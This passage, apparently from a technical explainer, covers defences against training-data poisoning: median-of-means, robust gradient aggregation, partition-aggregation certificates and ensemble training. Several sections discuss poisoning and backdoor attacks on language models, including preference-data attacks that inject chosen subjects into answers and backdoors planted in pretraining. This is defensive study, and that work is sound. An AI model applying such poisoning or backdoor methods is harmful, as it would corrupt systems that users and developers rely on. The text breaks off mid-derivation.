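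More blocks let the median tolerate more bad points but make each block mean less precise. According to *Mean estimation and regression under heavy-tailed distributions* (2019), the typical error of a block mean is $\sigma/\sqrt{n/K}$ for $K$ blocks, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the data. The last column of the table uses clean data from an exponential distribution, which has a long right tail. For such data, most block means fall slightly below the true mean, so their median is too low.

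| Blocks | Points per block | Bad points withstood | Typical error of a clean block mean | Median-of-means on clean exponential data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 0 | 0.03σ | correct on average |
| 21 | 47–48 | 10 | 0.14σ | 0.7% too low |
| 100 | 10 | 49 | 0.32σ | 3% too low |
| 500 | 2 | 249 | 0.71σ | 16% too low |
| 1,000 | 1 | 499 | 1.00σ | 31% too low |

The method is the ordinary mean with one block and the ordinary median with 1,000. On clean normal data, its efficiency falls from 100% with one block to about 65% with 21, and hardly changes as more blocks are added. With 21 blocks, ten bad points can raise the estimate at most to the largest of the eleven clean block means, which is on average about 0.23σ too high.

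Laforgue, Staerman and Clémençon (2020) analyse this choice in *Generalization Bounds in the Presence of Outliers* and require more than twice as many blocks as bad points. If 1% of the data is bad, each block must have fewer than 50 points, however large the dataset is. The guaranteed accuracy therefore stops improving as the dataset grows. Someone who doesn't know the number of bad points can overestimate it, and the guarantee still holds but is less precise.

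The same method works for models. *On deviation probabilities in non-parametric regression with heavy-tailed noise* (2023) fits a separate regression estimate to each block and uses the median of their predictions. As with means, the guarantee holds only if the number of bad examples is less than half the number of blocks. For classifiers, a vote replaces the median, and counting the votes can certify individual predictions.

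### Using the median during training

Training a separate model on each block leaves every model with little data. Lecué and Lerasle instead train one model on all the blocks and use the median to compare it with a rival. The best function $f^*$ in a family has an expected loss no higher than that of any other function $g$, so it solves

$$\min_f\ \max_g\ \mathbb{E}\,[\ell_f - \ell_g],$$

where $\ell_f$ is the squared error of $f$ on an example. Lecué and Lerasle replace the expectation with the median, over blocks, of the average difference in loss.

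Suppose we use this method to compare the true line for the rods with a flat line at 12 grams. Over all eleven entries, including the 600-centimetre one, the true line has a total squared error of about 1.4 million and the flat line only 440. If we split the rods into three blocks, the bad entry affects only one. The true line has the lower error in the other two, so it wins on the median.

The algorithm keeps a current model $f$ and a competing model $g$. At each step, it computes the difference between their losses on every block, then uses only the block with the median difference to improve both models. Shuffling the examples into new blocks before each step helps the algorithm avoid getting stuck. Shuffling also gives a way to find outliers, because a bad example rarely belongs to the median block.

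The theory covers bad inputs as well as bad labels, so it includes leverage points, which make regression with a convex robust loss fail. If the number of blocks $K$ is at least eight times the number of outliers and large enough for the complexity of the model, the squared prediction error is at most proportional to $K/n$. However, the proof allows at most one outlier in 768 examples, or 0.13%. It also assumes that the average of any two functions in the family belongs to the family, which is true of linear models but generally not of neural networks of a fixed size. Lecué and Lerasle do not prove that their algorithms converge, and leave this to later work.

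### When combining models protects

Resistance to bad data requires both a limit on how many members a bad example can reach and a combining rule with a positive breakdown point. To see how the two interact, suppose the combined prediction fails only if at least $q$ members fail, and a member fails only if at least $b$ bad examples reach it. If each example reaches at most $r$ members, then $k$ bad examples can enter members' training data at most $kr$ times in total. Making $q$ members fail takes at least $qb$ entries, so the attacker needs

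$$k \ge \frac{qb}{r}.$$

The table applies this to 1,000 numbers and 21 members, rounding up to whole examples.

| Each member computes | Data | Combined by | $q$ | $b$ | $r$ | Bad examples needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | Shared | Average | 1 | 1 | 21 | 1 |
| Mean | Shared | Median | 11 | 1 | 21 | 1 |
| Mean | Separate blocks | Average | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Mean | Separate blocks | Median | 11 | 1 | 1 | 11 |
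| Median | Separate blocks | Median | 11 | 24 | 1 | 264 |

When the members are fragile, neither separate data nor a median is enough by itself. Robust members greatly increase the number of bad points needed to break the ensemble. The median of block medians still breaks when about a quarter of the data is bad, because an attacker needs to corrupt only half of the points in half of the blocks. Breaking a single median of all 1,000 numbers would take 500 bad ones.

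### Robust averages of gradients

The same principle applies when many machines share the work of training. Each machine computes a gradient on its own data, and a central server averages the gradients and updates the model. A machine with corrupted data or software may send any vector. Researchers call such machines Byzantine, and *Theoretical Foundations of Communication-Efficient, Robust, and Practical Distributed and Federated Optimization* (2026) notes that a single one can distort the average arbitrarily.

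The server can replace the average with a more robust rule. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Sparse Learning Revisited* (2026) takes the median or a trimmed mean of each coordinate separately. Trimming works if the share removed at each end is at least the share of Byzantine machines, and the median works if most machines are honest. The server can also use the geometric median, the vector with the smallest total distance to all the gradients. For this rule, *Stochastic and Noisy Oracles in Smooth Continuous Optimization* (2026) suggests adjusting how many examples each machine uses so that gradients from honest machines are about equally noisy.

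*Distributed Statistical Machine Learning in Adversarial Settings* (2017) extends median-of-means to gradients. The server divides the machines into groups, averages the gradients within each group and takes the geometric median of the group averages. With only one group, the result is the ordinary average of all the gradients, and with one group per machine, it is their geometric median.

These rules are much weaker for large models. With 10% bad data, the median of one normally distributed coordinate can shift by 0.14 standard deviations. If an attacker shifts all $d$ coordinates this far, the whole vector moves by $0.14\sqrt d$ standard deviations, which is about 4,400 for a model with a billion parameters. In *A Practical and Secure Byzantine Robust Aggregator*, Lee, Kolluri and colleagues (2025) class the coordinate-wise median, the trimmed mean and the geometric median as weak because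 their worst-case errors grow with $\sqrt d$.

Their own method, RandEigen, has an error bound that doesn't grow with $d$. It repeatedly looks for the direction in which the gradients vary most and removes the gradients that lie far out in that direction. The proof assumes that fewer than one in twelve gradients are corrupt, though the method also worked in experiments with 20% corrupt. It stopped all ten attacks that Lee and colleagues tested, and reduced accuracy by at most two percentage points when there was no attack.

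When one organisation trains on a single shuffled dataset, bad examples are spread across its machines. If 1% of examples are bad, 63% of batches of 100 contain at least one, so a median of the batches' gradients can fail for the same reason as a median of models each trained on 100 examples. Smaller batches reduce the problem, but the server must then compare many more gradients.

Poisoned examples can also produce gradients that look ordinary. Lee and colleagues examined attacks in which the corrupted gradients were much larger than the clean ones and therefore easy to remove. They acknowledge that an attack might succeed without shifting any single update very far. *Theoretical Foundations of Communication-Efficient, Robust, and Practical Distributed and Federated Optimization* cites two attacks designed to get past the standard robust rules.

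## Splitting the data and voting

Poisoned examples that look ordinary can get past a rule that removes unusual gradients. Partition aggregation avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on recognising bad examples. It splits the data into separate parts, as the medians over blocks do, trains one ensemble member on each part, and combines their predictions by vote. We can work out from the votes on a given input how many training examples an attacker could change without changing the prediction.

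### One model for each part

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, gave a version for neural networks with $K$ parts:

1. Compute a whole number $h(z)$ from each training example $z$ by a fixed rule, called a hash function, and put the example in the part whose number is the remainder of $h(z)$ after division by $K$.
2. Train one model on each part.
3. For a new input, let every model vote for a class and return the class with the most votes. If there is a tie, return the tied class that comes first in a fixed order.

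For images, Levine and Feizi used the sum of the pixel values as $h(z)$. The part an example goes into must depend only on the example itself. If we assigned examples to the parts in rotation, inserting one example at the front of the dataset would move every later example to a different part. Training must also be repeatable, so Levine and Feizi sorted the examples in each part and fixed the random seeds.

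Inserting or deleting one example changes one part, and therefore at most one model and one vote. The most harmful change moves a vote from the winning class $a$ to a rival $b$, which narrows the gap between them by two. If the classes have $v_a$ and $v_b$ votes, the gap after $\rho$ changes is at least $v_a - v_b - 2\rho$. The prediction is safe while this is at least 0, or at least 1 if $b$ would win a tie. The certified radius is therefore

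$$\rho(x) = \min_{b \ne a} \left\lfloor \frac{v_a - v_b - t_b}{2} \right\rfloor,$$

where $t_b$ is 1 if $b$ wins ties against $a$ and 0 otherwise.

Suppose 50 models classify a photograph. One class gets 34 votes, another gets 12, and the other 4 votes are spread among the remaining classes. Inserting or deleting 11 training examples can at worst produce a tie at 23 votes each, so the prediction withstands 11 such changes if ties go to the original winner, and 10 if they don't. Altering an example counts as a deletion plus an insertion, because the altered version may land in a different part. A prediction that withstands 11 insertions or deletions is therefore guaranteed to withstand only five altered examples.

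Users can apply this without a clean copy of the data. If an attacker has already inserted up to 11 examples, the votes guarantee that the ensemble would have given the same answer without those examples. Wang and Feizi (2023) note in *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* that this also protects against backdoors, as long as the trigger would not fool models trained on clean data.

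The proof requires that each corrupted item can affect at most one part, which is harder to ensure when examples depend on each other, as nodes in a graph may. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) extends the method to graphs by splitting the data so that each edge or label is in exactly one part.

### The first certificates

Levine and Feizi certified at least half of the test images against more than 500 insertions or deletions on MNIST (about 0.8% of the training set) and nine on CIFAR-10 (about 0.02%). The median radius in the table is the largest number of changes at which at least half of the test images have a correct and certified prediction.

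| Dataset | Parts | Examples per part | Accuracy of one member | Accuracy of the vote | Median radius | Share of training set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 50 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 | 0.75% |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 20 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 | 0.85% |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 1,000 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 | 0.018% |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 200 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 | 0.010% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 50 | 23.2% | 44.5% | none | none |
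| Traffic signs | 50 | 784 | 73.9% | 89.2% | 20 | 0.051% |

Even a unanimous vote has a radius of at most $K/2$. With $m$ examples in each part, this is $1/(2m)$ of the training set, or 2.5% for parts of 20 and 0.05% for parts of 1,000. Tasks that a model can learn from few examples are therefore much easier to protect. On MNIST, a member trained on 20 digits is wrong half the time, but the members make different mistakes, so the right digit usually wins by a wide margin. On CIFAR-10, smaller parts make the members so inaccurate that the median radius falls even though the limit of $K/2$ rises.

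Levine and Feizi also gave a version for attackers who can change labels but not images. All the members share features learned from the unlabelled images. Only the labels are split among them, so each flipped label affects one part. On CIFAR-10 with 1,000 parts, the vote was 89.0% accurate and the median radius was 392 flipped labels, or 0.8% of the training set.

### Random samples, overlapping parts and run-offs

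Bagging has a similar guarantee, which Jia, Cao and Gong (2020), in *Intrinsic Certified Robustness of Bagging against Data Poisoning Attacks*, derived for any training algorithm. When an attacker has altered $\rho$ of the $n$ training examples, a member's random sample of $m$ is clean with probability $(1-\rho/n)^m$. At worst, every member without a clean sample switches from the winning class to a rival. With very many members, the prediction is therefore safe as long as

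$$2\left[1 - \left(1 - \frac{\rho}{n}\right)^m\right] < p_a - p_b,$$

where $p_a$ and $p_b$ are the two classes' shares of the vote. For 60,000 training examples, samples of 100 and a gap of 0.6, the radius is 213 altered examples. Jia and colleagues proved that no larger radius is possible without assumptions about the training algorithm.

Nobody can train a model on every possible sample, so the vote shares are estimates from a limited number of members, and each certificate has a small chance of being wrong. With 1,000 members, each trained on a sample of 100 examples, Jia and colleagues certified correct predictions for 91.1% of MNIST test images against 100 poisoned examples.

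Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation*, compared training on separate parts of the data with training on random samples, using CIFAR-10 with ten poisoned examples. The method using separate parts certified more than 46% of the test images with no chance of error, while the one using random samples certified less than 40% with a 0.1% error rate. However, the two certificates allow slightly different attacks.

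Their own method, Finite Aggregation, keeps the fixed split but lets the training sets overlap. It divides the data into $Kd$ small parts and sends each part to $d$ of $Kd$ members. A member still trains on about $1/K$ of the data, and an example still reaches $1/K$ of the members, but we now know which members an example can reach and how they vote. With $K = 50$ and $d = 32$, there are 1,600 members, and each example reaches 32 of them. If 20 of those vote for the winning class, 8 for the rival and 4 for other classes, corrupting all 32 narrows the gap between the first two by at most $2 \times 20 + 4 = 44$ votes, compared with 64 under the plain certificate.

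With these settings, the share of CIFAR-10 test images certified against ten changes rose from 46.4% to 50.3%. The largest gains were 3.1 percentage points on MNIST, 3.9 on CIFAR-10 and 4.8 on the traffic signs, and all three required 32 times as many models.

*Run-Off Election* (Rezaei, Banihashem and colleagues, 2023) changes the vote instead. The plain certificate makes no use of members that vote for neither of the top two classes, so this method adds a second round in which every member votes for whichever of those two it scores higher.

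Suppose 50 members give 20 votes to "dog", 14 to "cat" and 2 to each of eight other classes. With ties going to "dog", the plain certificate is 3. If 12 of the 16 members who voted for other classes prefer "dog" to "cat", the second round ends 32 to 18, and an attacker needs eight changes to reverse the result.

The attacker could also try to eliminate "dog" in the first round, or get a third class into the second round to beat it. Eliminating "dog" would take at least nine changes here. If every other class would lose to "dog" by more than "cat" does, a third class would not help either, and the certified radius is 7. In general, Rezaei and colleagues compute a bound for each round and take the smaller one.

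Adding the run-off to Finite Aggregation raised the certified share by up to 4.8 points on MNIST, 4.7 on CIFAR-10 and 3.5 on the traffic signs. In some settings, a run-off among members trained on a plain split of the data beat Finite Aggregation with about one thirty-second of the training computation.

### Looking inside the members

These certificates assume that a single bad example gives the attacker full control of any member it reaches. In the earlier formula $k \ge qb/r$, this means $b = 1$, where $b$ is the number of bad examples needed to make a member fail. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles Against Label Poisoning* (Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues, 2026) replaces this assumption with a calculation. Its method, EnsembleCert, finds the smallest number of flipped labels that would make each member vote for each class, then finds the set of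 members the attacker could change to alter the ensemble's prediction with the fewest flips in total.

For example, if ten members vote 8 to 2 and the winner also wins ties, the usual radius is 3. If changing any member's vote takes 40 flipped labels, the attacker needs 160 flips to change four votes and overturn the result, so the radius is 159.

Computing these numbers exactly is too slow for most networks. Mohgaonkar and colleagues mainly use infinitely wide networks, which mathematicians can treat as simpler models based on the similarity $Q$ between inputs. With two classes and strong regularisation, the prediction for $x$ is the sign of

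$$\sum_i y_i\,Q(x_i, x),$$

where each label $y_i$ is $+1$ or $-1$. Flipping a label reverses its term, so the quickest attack flips the labels that contribute most to the current answer, starting with the largest.

On CIFAR-10, the median radius was 219 flipped labels for an ensemble with 10 parts and 173 for one with 1,000. On MNIST, it was 356 with 12 parts and 82 with 1,200. The usual certificate could never give a radius above 5 with 10 parts or 6 with 12. In a test on the digits 1 and 7, a single model trained on all the data still had a certified accuracy of nearly 80% at the number of flips where the best ensemble's was zero.

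Splitting helps when the members are fragile or when we can prove nothing about them, but if they are already robust, it can lose some of that robustness, as it did with the median of block medians.

However, the comparison between few parts and many holds only for one kind of ensemble member. With weak regularisation, more parts increased the median radius. Levine and Feizi's original label-flip ensembles, which used different members, had higher median radii than either small ensemble (392 on CIFAR-10 with 1,000 parts and 485 on MNIST with 1,200). The new results also cover only flipped labels, and the exact calculation applies only approximately to a finite network.

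### Certificates for generated text

A language model produces text one token at a time, and each token depends on the earlier ones, so an attacker who changes the first token may change everything that follows. Ghitu and Wicker (2026), in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, handle this by having the members vote on every token and continue from the winning one. The certified radius for a passage is the smallest radius of any token in it.

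Many changes to a text are harmless, so Ghitu and Wicker also certify that an attacker cannot produce a particular unwanted output. This usually gives a larger radius than certifying that the output cannot change at all. If a token wins by 34 votes to 12, an attacker must change 11 votes to bring the runner-up level, but 17 to do the same for a token with no votes.

In their largest experiment, they split 50,000 examples of software tool use into 500 parts of 100 and fine-tuned a small language model on each. The median radius for the choice of tool was 249 changes, or 0.5% of the data, just below the maximum of 250. The members were therefore almost unanimous, but the ensemble chose the right tool only 67% of the time, so a prediction certified as stable can still be wrong.

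Guarantees for free text were much weaker. Ghitu and Wicker split a dataset of human preferences between answers into 20 parts. For the model OLMo-1B, the plain vote guaranteed on average the first 6.1 tokens against one changed example, and 0.5 tokens against nine. A run-off raised these averages to 8.1 and 0.8.

They also tested real attacks that manipulated 10% of the preference data to push a chosen subject into the models' answers. The table shows how often the attacks succeeded when the models sampled their answers fairly randomly (temperature 0.8).

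| Subject | OLMo-1B, single | OLMo-1B, ensemble | Gemma2-2B, single | Gemma2-2B, ensemble | Qwen1.5-4B, single | Qwen1.5-4B, ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immigration | 15.7% | 0.0% | 3.3% | 0.4% | 40.5% | 2.9% |
| Trump | 47.0% | 1.9% | 5.9% | 1.6% | 32.3% | 1.5% |
| Starbucks | 37.1% | 3.0% | 8.4% | 0.9% | 11.9% | 0.2% |
| Tesla | 48.9% | 5.7% | 13.3% | 1.1% | 31.1% | 1.9% |

The certificates cannot explain these results, because a vote among 20 members can never be certified against more than ten changes, and the attacks made far more. One possible reason is that each member is trained on only a twentieth of the poisoned examples, and Souly and colleagues found that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the data. The vote also removes a subject that only a minority of the members bring up.

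### Limiting how far each example can move

Most of these certificates allow the attacker to rewrite a poisoned example completely. An attacker who has to keep images looking normal has less freedom, and a certificate can be designed to use that restriction. *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (Rose and Oprea, 2026) sets separate limits on how many training examples the attacker can alter, how far they can move each input, how much they can change its label, and how far a backdoor trigger can move the test input.

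In this method, each member trains on a random sample with noise added to the inputs, and sometimes to the labels. The test input also receives noise. An f-divergence, which measures how much two distributions differ, is used to compare the noisy samples from clean data with those from poisoned data. If the two distributions differ little, no training algorithm can produce very different votes from them.

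The simplest case uses the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. Suppose the attacker can move each altered training input by at most $\varepsilon_x$ and cannot change the labels or the test input. With normal noise of standard deviation $\sigma$, the distance between the two distributions is at most

$$\tau = \sum_{s=0}^{m} \Pr(s)\left[2\Phi\!\left(\frac{\varepsilon_x\sqrt{s}}{2\sigma}\right) - 1\right],$$

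where $\Pr(s)$ is the probability that a sample of $m$ examples contains $s$ altered ones. No class's share of the vote can change by more than $\tau$, so the prediction is safe if the gap exceeds $2\tau$.

If $\varepsilon_x$ has no limit, the bracket is 1 whenever the sample contains an altered example, and the formula reduces to the bagging certificate. For samples of 100 and 1% altered examples, $\tau$ is then 0.63, so even a unanimous vote has no certificate. If $\varepsilon_x$ equals $\sigma$, $\tau$ falls to 0.29 and a gap of 0.58 is enough for a certificate.

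In a backdoor test on the digits 1 and 7, Rose and Oprea kept certified accuracy above 45% with 2% of the training examples poisoned. RAB, an earlier method that adds noise but trains every ensemble member on the full dataset, certified almost nothing when more than 0.5% were poisoned.

The benefit depends on a tight limit on how much each example can change. On the full MNIST dataset, it nearly disappeared when the allowed distance per image rose from 1 to 2, because the noise needed to hide larger changes also makes the images harder to classify. Noisy labels helped only on tasks with two classes. The method also needs thousands of ensemble members (10,000 for MNIST) and doesn't cover inserted or deleted examples.

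### Certified radius and breakdown point

A certified radius applies to a single prediction, whereas a breakdown point describes a whole estimator. The 50 models that gave a radius of 11 on one photograph could give 25 on an easy one and 0 on a hard one. The radius is also a count of training examples, so the fraction it represents depends on the size of the dataset. Eleven examples are 0.022% of a training set of 50,000. If the dataset doubles but the number of parts stays at 50, the same votes guarantee only 0.011%.

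A certificate also stops holding as soon as a different class might win, which happens well before breakdown. This makes the radius more like Ke and Avella Medina's threshold breakdown point, which is defined for an error of a chosen size.

The breakdown point is an exact threshold, since some attack of that size succeeds, whereas a certified radius is normally a lower bound. If the radius is 11, changing the prediction might take 12 insertions or hundreds.

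Researchers usually report certified accuracy, the share of inputs in a test set with a correct prediction and a radius of at least $\rho$. This assumes that the attacker can poison the data differently for each input. Suppose a test set has two inputs, both predicted correctly, and one insertion can change either prediction but not both. The certified accuracy for one insertion is then 0%, although no single insertion can lower the accuracy below 50%. In *On Collective Robustness of Bagging Against Data Poisoning*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2022) instead compute how many predictions one poisoned dataset can change at once. Wang and colleagues found little difference between the two approaches for a single insertion or deletion on CIFAR-10 with 50 parts. They certified 67.9% of predictions separately and guaranteed an accuracy of 68.8% for the whole test set.

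### Small parts, shared pretraining and cost

A common objection to partition aggregation is that members trained on little data are weak. On CIFAR-10, splitting the data into 1,000 parts instead of 50 lowered the vote's accuracy from 70% to 45%. Better use of each example can offset some of this loss. In *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (Wang, Levine and Feizi, 2022), better data augmentation, which creates altered copies of the training images, doubled the certified robustness on CIFAR-10 and tripled it on the traffic signs without lowering accuracy. Jointly trained ensembles avoid small parts, but a bad example can then affect every member.

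Shared pretraining also makes the members stronger, but the guarantee doesn't cover the pretraining data. Levine and Feizi's label-flip ensemble reached 91% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 50 parts, compared with 70% for the general version, because its members shared features learned from all the images. Its certificate is valid only if those images are trustworthy. Ghitu and Wicker's 500 members all started from the same pretrained language model. A backdoor planted during its pretraining would reach all 500, and their certificates for fine-tuning data would not detect it. These certificates are still useful when the fine-tuning data comes from a less trusted source than the pretraining data. Certifying the pretraining data in the same way would require pretraining every member separately.

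Computation is less of a problem in training than in use. Each example trains only one member, so splitting the data into more parts doesn't necessarily increase the total training. Wang and Feizi also made the members narrower, dividing the width of each layer by $\sqrt K$, because the computation grows roughly with the square of the width. On a version of ImageNet with small images, training 16 members took 2.9 hours, compared with 5.3 hours for one full-size model. But classifying the 50,000 validation images took 78 seconds instead of 14. In the tool-use experiment, running all 500 members one after another on a single processor raised the response time from 0.3 to 150 seconds. Running them in parallel would remove most of the delay but wouldn't reduce the total computation.

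### Limits for any learner

Some of the weakness of these certificates comes from the problem itself. Under the Lethal Dose Conjecture, if the most efficient learner needs $n_0$ clean examples to get an input right, no defence with $n$ training examples can tolerate more than $n/n_0$ poisoned ones, up to a constant factor. Partition aggregation with parts of size $n_0$ has $n/n_0$ members, so if the conjecture is true, it is already close to optimal.

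Wang and colleagues proved the conjecture for several types of classification problem and gave a general argument for it. Suppose the data could come from either of two distributions that require different answers, and let $\delta$ be the total variation distance between them. Telling them apart requires on the order of $1/\delta$ examples. An attacker can make data from one look exactly like data from the other by changing $\delta n$ of its $n$ examples.

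*On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning* (Hanneke, Mahmoody and colleagues, 2022) studies an attacker who knows the test input and can replace a share $\eta$ of the training data. It assumes that some function in the chosen family classifies everything correctly. The lowest error that any learner can guarantee is then proportional to $d\eta$, where $d$ is the family's VC dimension. The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs that the family's functions can label in every possible way.

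When many inputs are rare, an attacker can cause an error rate much larger than the fraction of the data they change. Suppose 50 kinds of coin each make up 0.1% of the data, and the label of one kind tells us nothing about the others. An attacker who can change 0.2% of the data can relabel every example of the kind that the test will use. The learner cannot distinguish these labels from true ones, so it can do no better than guess. Since the 50 kinds make up 5% of test inputs, guessing on them gives an overall error of at least about 2.5%.

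The limits are worse when even the best function makes mistakes. Hanneke and colleagues showed that for any deterministic learner, including partition aggregation, there is a task on which such an attacker can at least double the best function's error rate. Chornomaz, Koren and colleagues (2025) proved in *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning* that learners that make random choices can do better. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, these learners' smallest possible extra error is about $\sqrt{d\eta}$. If $d\eta$ is 0.0001, this is 0.01, a hundred times as large as $d\eta$.

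The square root appears even with a single biased coin. Suppose a learner sees many tosses and must predict one more, whose outcome the attacker knows. A deterministic learner switches its prediction from tails to heads when the share of heads passes some threshold. If the true share is close to that threshold, the attacker can change a few tosses to produce whichever prediction is wrong. A randomised learner can raise its probability of predicting heads gradually, over a range of width about $\sqrt\eta$ around one half. Changing a share $\eta$ of the tosses then moves this probability by only about $\eta/\sqrt\eta = \sqrt\eta$. The gradual switch also lowers accuracy by at most about $\sqrt\eta$, because the two predictions are almost equally good when the coin is nearly fair.

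## Responsibility routing in jointly trained ensembles

Partition aggregation limits the damage from a bad example by keeping it out of most members' training data, but this leaves each member with little data. Alternatively, all the members can train on the full dataset, with each example's gradient divided among them so that the members that already fit the example best get the largest shares. A member's share is its responsibility for the example. If one member fits a poisoned example much better than the others do, that member learns from it and the others hardly change.

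### Sorting an unlabelled pile

Responsibilities come from the statistics of mixtures. Suppose the eleven genuine coins and eleven counterfeits lie in one unlabelled pile, and we want the average weight of each kind. We could compute the averages if we knew which coins were genuine, and we could guess which coins were genuine if we knew the averages. The EM algorithm alternates between these two problems. *Maximum Likelihood from Incomplete Data* (Dempster, Laird and Rubin, 1977) describes it in general form. The E-step uses the current averages to compute the probability that each coin belongs to each kind, and these probabilities are the responsibilities. The M-step computes new averages, with every coin counting towards both in proportion to its responsibilities.

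For the pile of coins, we start with guesses of 8.5 and 9.5 grams and assume that both kinds are equally common, each with a standard deviation of 0.5 grams. The E-step then gives a 10-gram coin a 98% probability of being the heavier kind, and a 9.5-gram coin an 88% probability. The M-step moves the two averages to 8.05 and 9.95 grams, and another round moves them to 8.00 and 10.00. The 10-gram coin barely affects the first update of the lighter kind's average, because it counts as only 2% of a coin there.

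Hasselblad and others had used these steps for particular mixtures since 1966. Hasselblad reported that every round increased the likelihood, but nobody in this group had proved it, according to the 1977 paper by Dempster and colleagues, which gave a general proof.

### Experts and a gate

In *Adaptive Mixtures of Local Experts*, Jacobs, Jordan and colleagues (1991) replaced the averages with neural networks, which they called experts. They also added a gating network, which looks at the input $x$ and gives each expert $i$ a share $g_i$, with the shares adding up to 1. If $\mu_i$ is the expert's output and $y$ the correct one, the loss is

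$$-\log \sum_i g_i\, e^{-\frac12\|y-\mu_i\|^2}.$$

Differentiating it shows that each expert's error $y - \mu_i$ pulls on that expert with weight

$$h_i = \frac{g_i\, e^{-\frac12\|y-\mu_i\|^2}}{\sum_j g_j\, e^{-\frac12\|y-\mu_j\|^2}}.$$

This is the same probability as in the E-step, but for an example and an expert. A simpler loss, which averages the experts' squared errors weighted by the gate's shares, has the opposite effect. Suppose the gate gives two experts equal shares, and their outputs miss the target by 1.5 and 3. Under the simpler loss, the gradients on their outputs have magnitudes 1.5 and 3.0, so the worse expert learns the example faster. With the weights $h_i$, which are 0.97 and 0.03, the magnitudes are 1.45 and 0.10.

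The gate's share $g_i$ depends only on the input, while the responsibility $h_i$ also depends on the label. Jacobs (2008) shows in *Mixtures-of-Experts* that the gradient for the gate is $h_i - g_i$, so training moves $g_i$ towards $h_i$. In the example above, the gate would learn to give the first expert more weight for similar inputs. After training there are no labels, and $g_i$ determines how much each expert contributes to a prediction.

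Jacobs and colleagues trained mixtures of four or eight very simple experts to tell four vowels apart, using recordings of 50 speakers, and tested them on 25 others. The mixtures classified 90% of the test cases correctly, the same as single networks with 6 or 12 hidden units, but needed about half as many passes through the data. The experts began with equal shares and all moved towards the same compromise. Once an expert happened to receive more error from one pair of similar vowels than from the other pair, it began to specialise. In every run, the gate ended up giving all but two or three experts a share of practically zero.

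The division of labour among experts can closely follow the structure of the task. In *A competitive modular connectionist architecture*, Jacobs and Jordan trained three experts of different sizes to identify or locate an object in an image, with a gate that received the current task as input. Locating the object is easier, and a network without hidden units can do it. The smallest expert always ended up with that task, and one of the larger experts learned to identify the objects. Jordan and Jacobs (1994) later trained tree-shaped mixtures with the EM algorithm in *Hierarchical Mixtures of Experts and the EM Algorithm*.

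A gate can leave a useless expert out of a prediction. But the gate is a network trained on the same data as the experts, so poisoned examples could train it to send any input with a trigger to the expert that learned the planted behaviour. An ensemble can use responsibilities during training without a gate, but it then has to combine its members' predictions in a fixed way, such as a plain average.

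### A loss that favours specialists

*Soft Specialists* (Cordero-Encinar, Tyukin and Duncan, 2026) takes this second approach to the further training of language models. The training data often conflict, for example when some examples reward helpfulness and others caution. An ensemble can keep several answers instead of the compromise that a single model has to settle on.

Each ensemble member (a "particle" in the paper) is a low-rank adapter, a small trainable correction to the weights of a frozen language model. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, a rank-4 correction has 8,000 numbers instead of a million. An ensemble of adapters therefore needs little more memory than one model. It still needs more computation because every training example must pass through every member.

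Let $p_i$ be the probability that member $i$ gives to the recorded label or response, and let $M$ be the number of members. The $\alpha$-Rényi loss of the ensemble on one example is

$$\ell_\alpha = -\frac1\alpha \log\left(\frac1M\sum_{i=1}^M p_i^{\alpha}\right), \qquad 0 < \alpha \le 1.$$

When $\alpha$ is close to zero, $p_i^\alpha$ is approximately $1 + \alpha \log p_i$, and the loss approaches the members' average loss,

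$$\ell_0 = -\frac1M\sum_{i=1}^M \log p_i.$$

Each member then has to do well on every example by itself. At $\alpha = 1$, the loss is the negative logarithm of the average probability, so one member that fits the example well is enough to keep the loss low.

Cordero-Encinar and colleagues illustrate the difference with two observations and three possible models. A generalist gives each observation a probability of 0.3. Each of two specialists gives 0.9 to one observation and 0.01 to the other. The table compares the loss per observation for an ensemble of the two specialists with the loss for two copies of the generalist.

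| $\alpha$ | Two specialists | Two generalists |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (limit) | 2.36 | 1.20 |
| 0.5 | 1.29 | 1.20 |
| 0.8 | 0.94 | 1.20 |
| 1 | 0.79 | 1.20 |

The specialists become the better choice when $0.9^\alpha + 0.01^\alpha$ exceeds $2 \times 0.3^\alpha$, which happens at an $\alpha$ of about 0.56.

If some parameter vector gives exactly the right probabilities for every input, the loss doesn't force the members to differ, because an ensemble of identical copies of that model has the lowest possible expected loss for every $\alpha$ up to 1. For $\alpha$ below 1, every optimal ensemble consists only of such correct models. At $\alpha = 1$, wrong models whose errors cancel are equally good. For a fair coin toss, two members that predict heads with probabilities 0.3 and 0.7 have the same expected loss at $\alpha = 1$ as two that predict 0.5. At $\alpha = 0.8$, the first pair has a higher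 expected loss (0.710 against 0.693).

The objective comes from Bayesian statistics, where the goal is to learn a distribution over parameters instead of a single vector. The full version therefore adds a penalty for distributions that differ from a chosen prior. This penalty is infinite for a finite set of members, so the paper proposes two substitutes. The first smooths the members into a continuous distribution and pushes nearby members apart, but the smoothing width is hard to choose for large models. The second, used in the experiments, is ordinary weight decay, which has no term to keep members apart.

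With weight decay alone, differences between the members depend mainly on their starting values. Members with identical starting values would have equal responsibilities for every example and receive identical gradients, so they would stay identical. The paper's sample code therefore gives each adapter different random starting values.

### Where each example's gradient goes

To find the pull of one example on member $i$, we differentiate $\ell_\alpha$ with respect to that member's parameters $\theta_i$. The derivative of $p_i^\alpha$ is $\alpha p_i^\alpha$ times the derivative of $\log p_i$. The factors $\alpha$ and $1/M$ both cancel, which leaves

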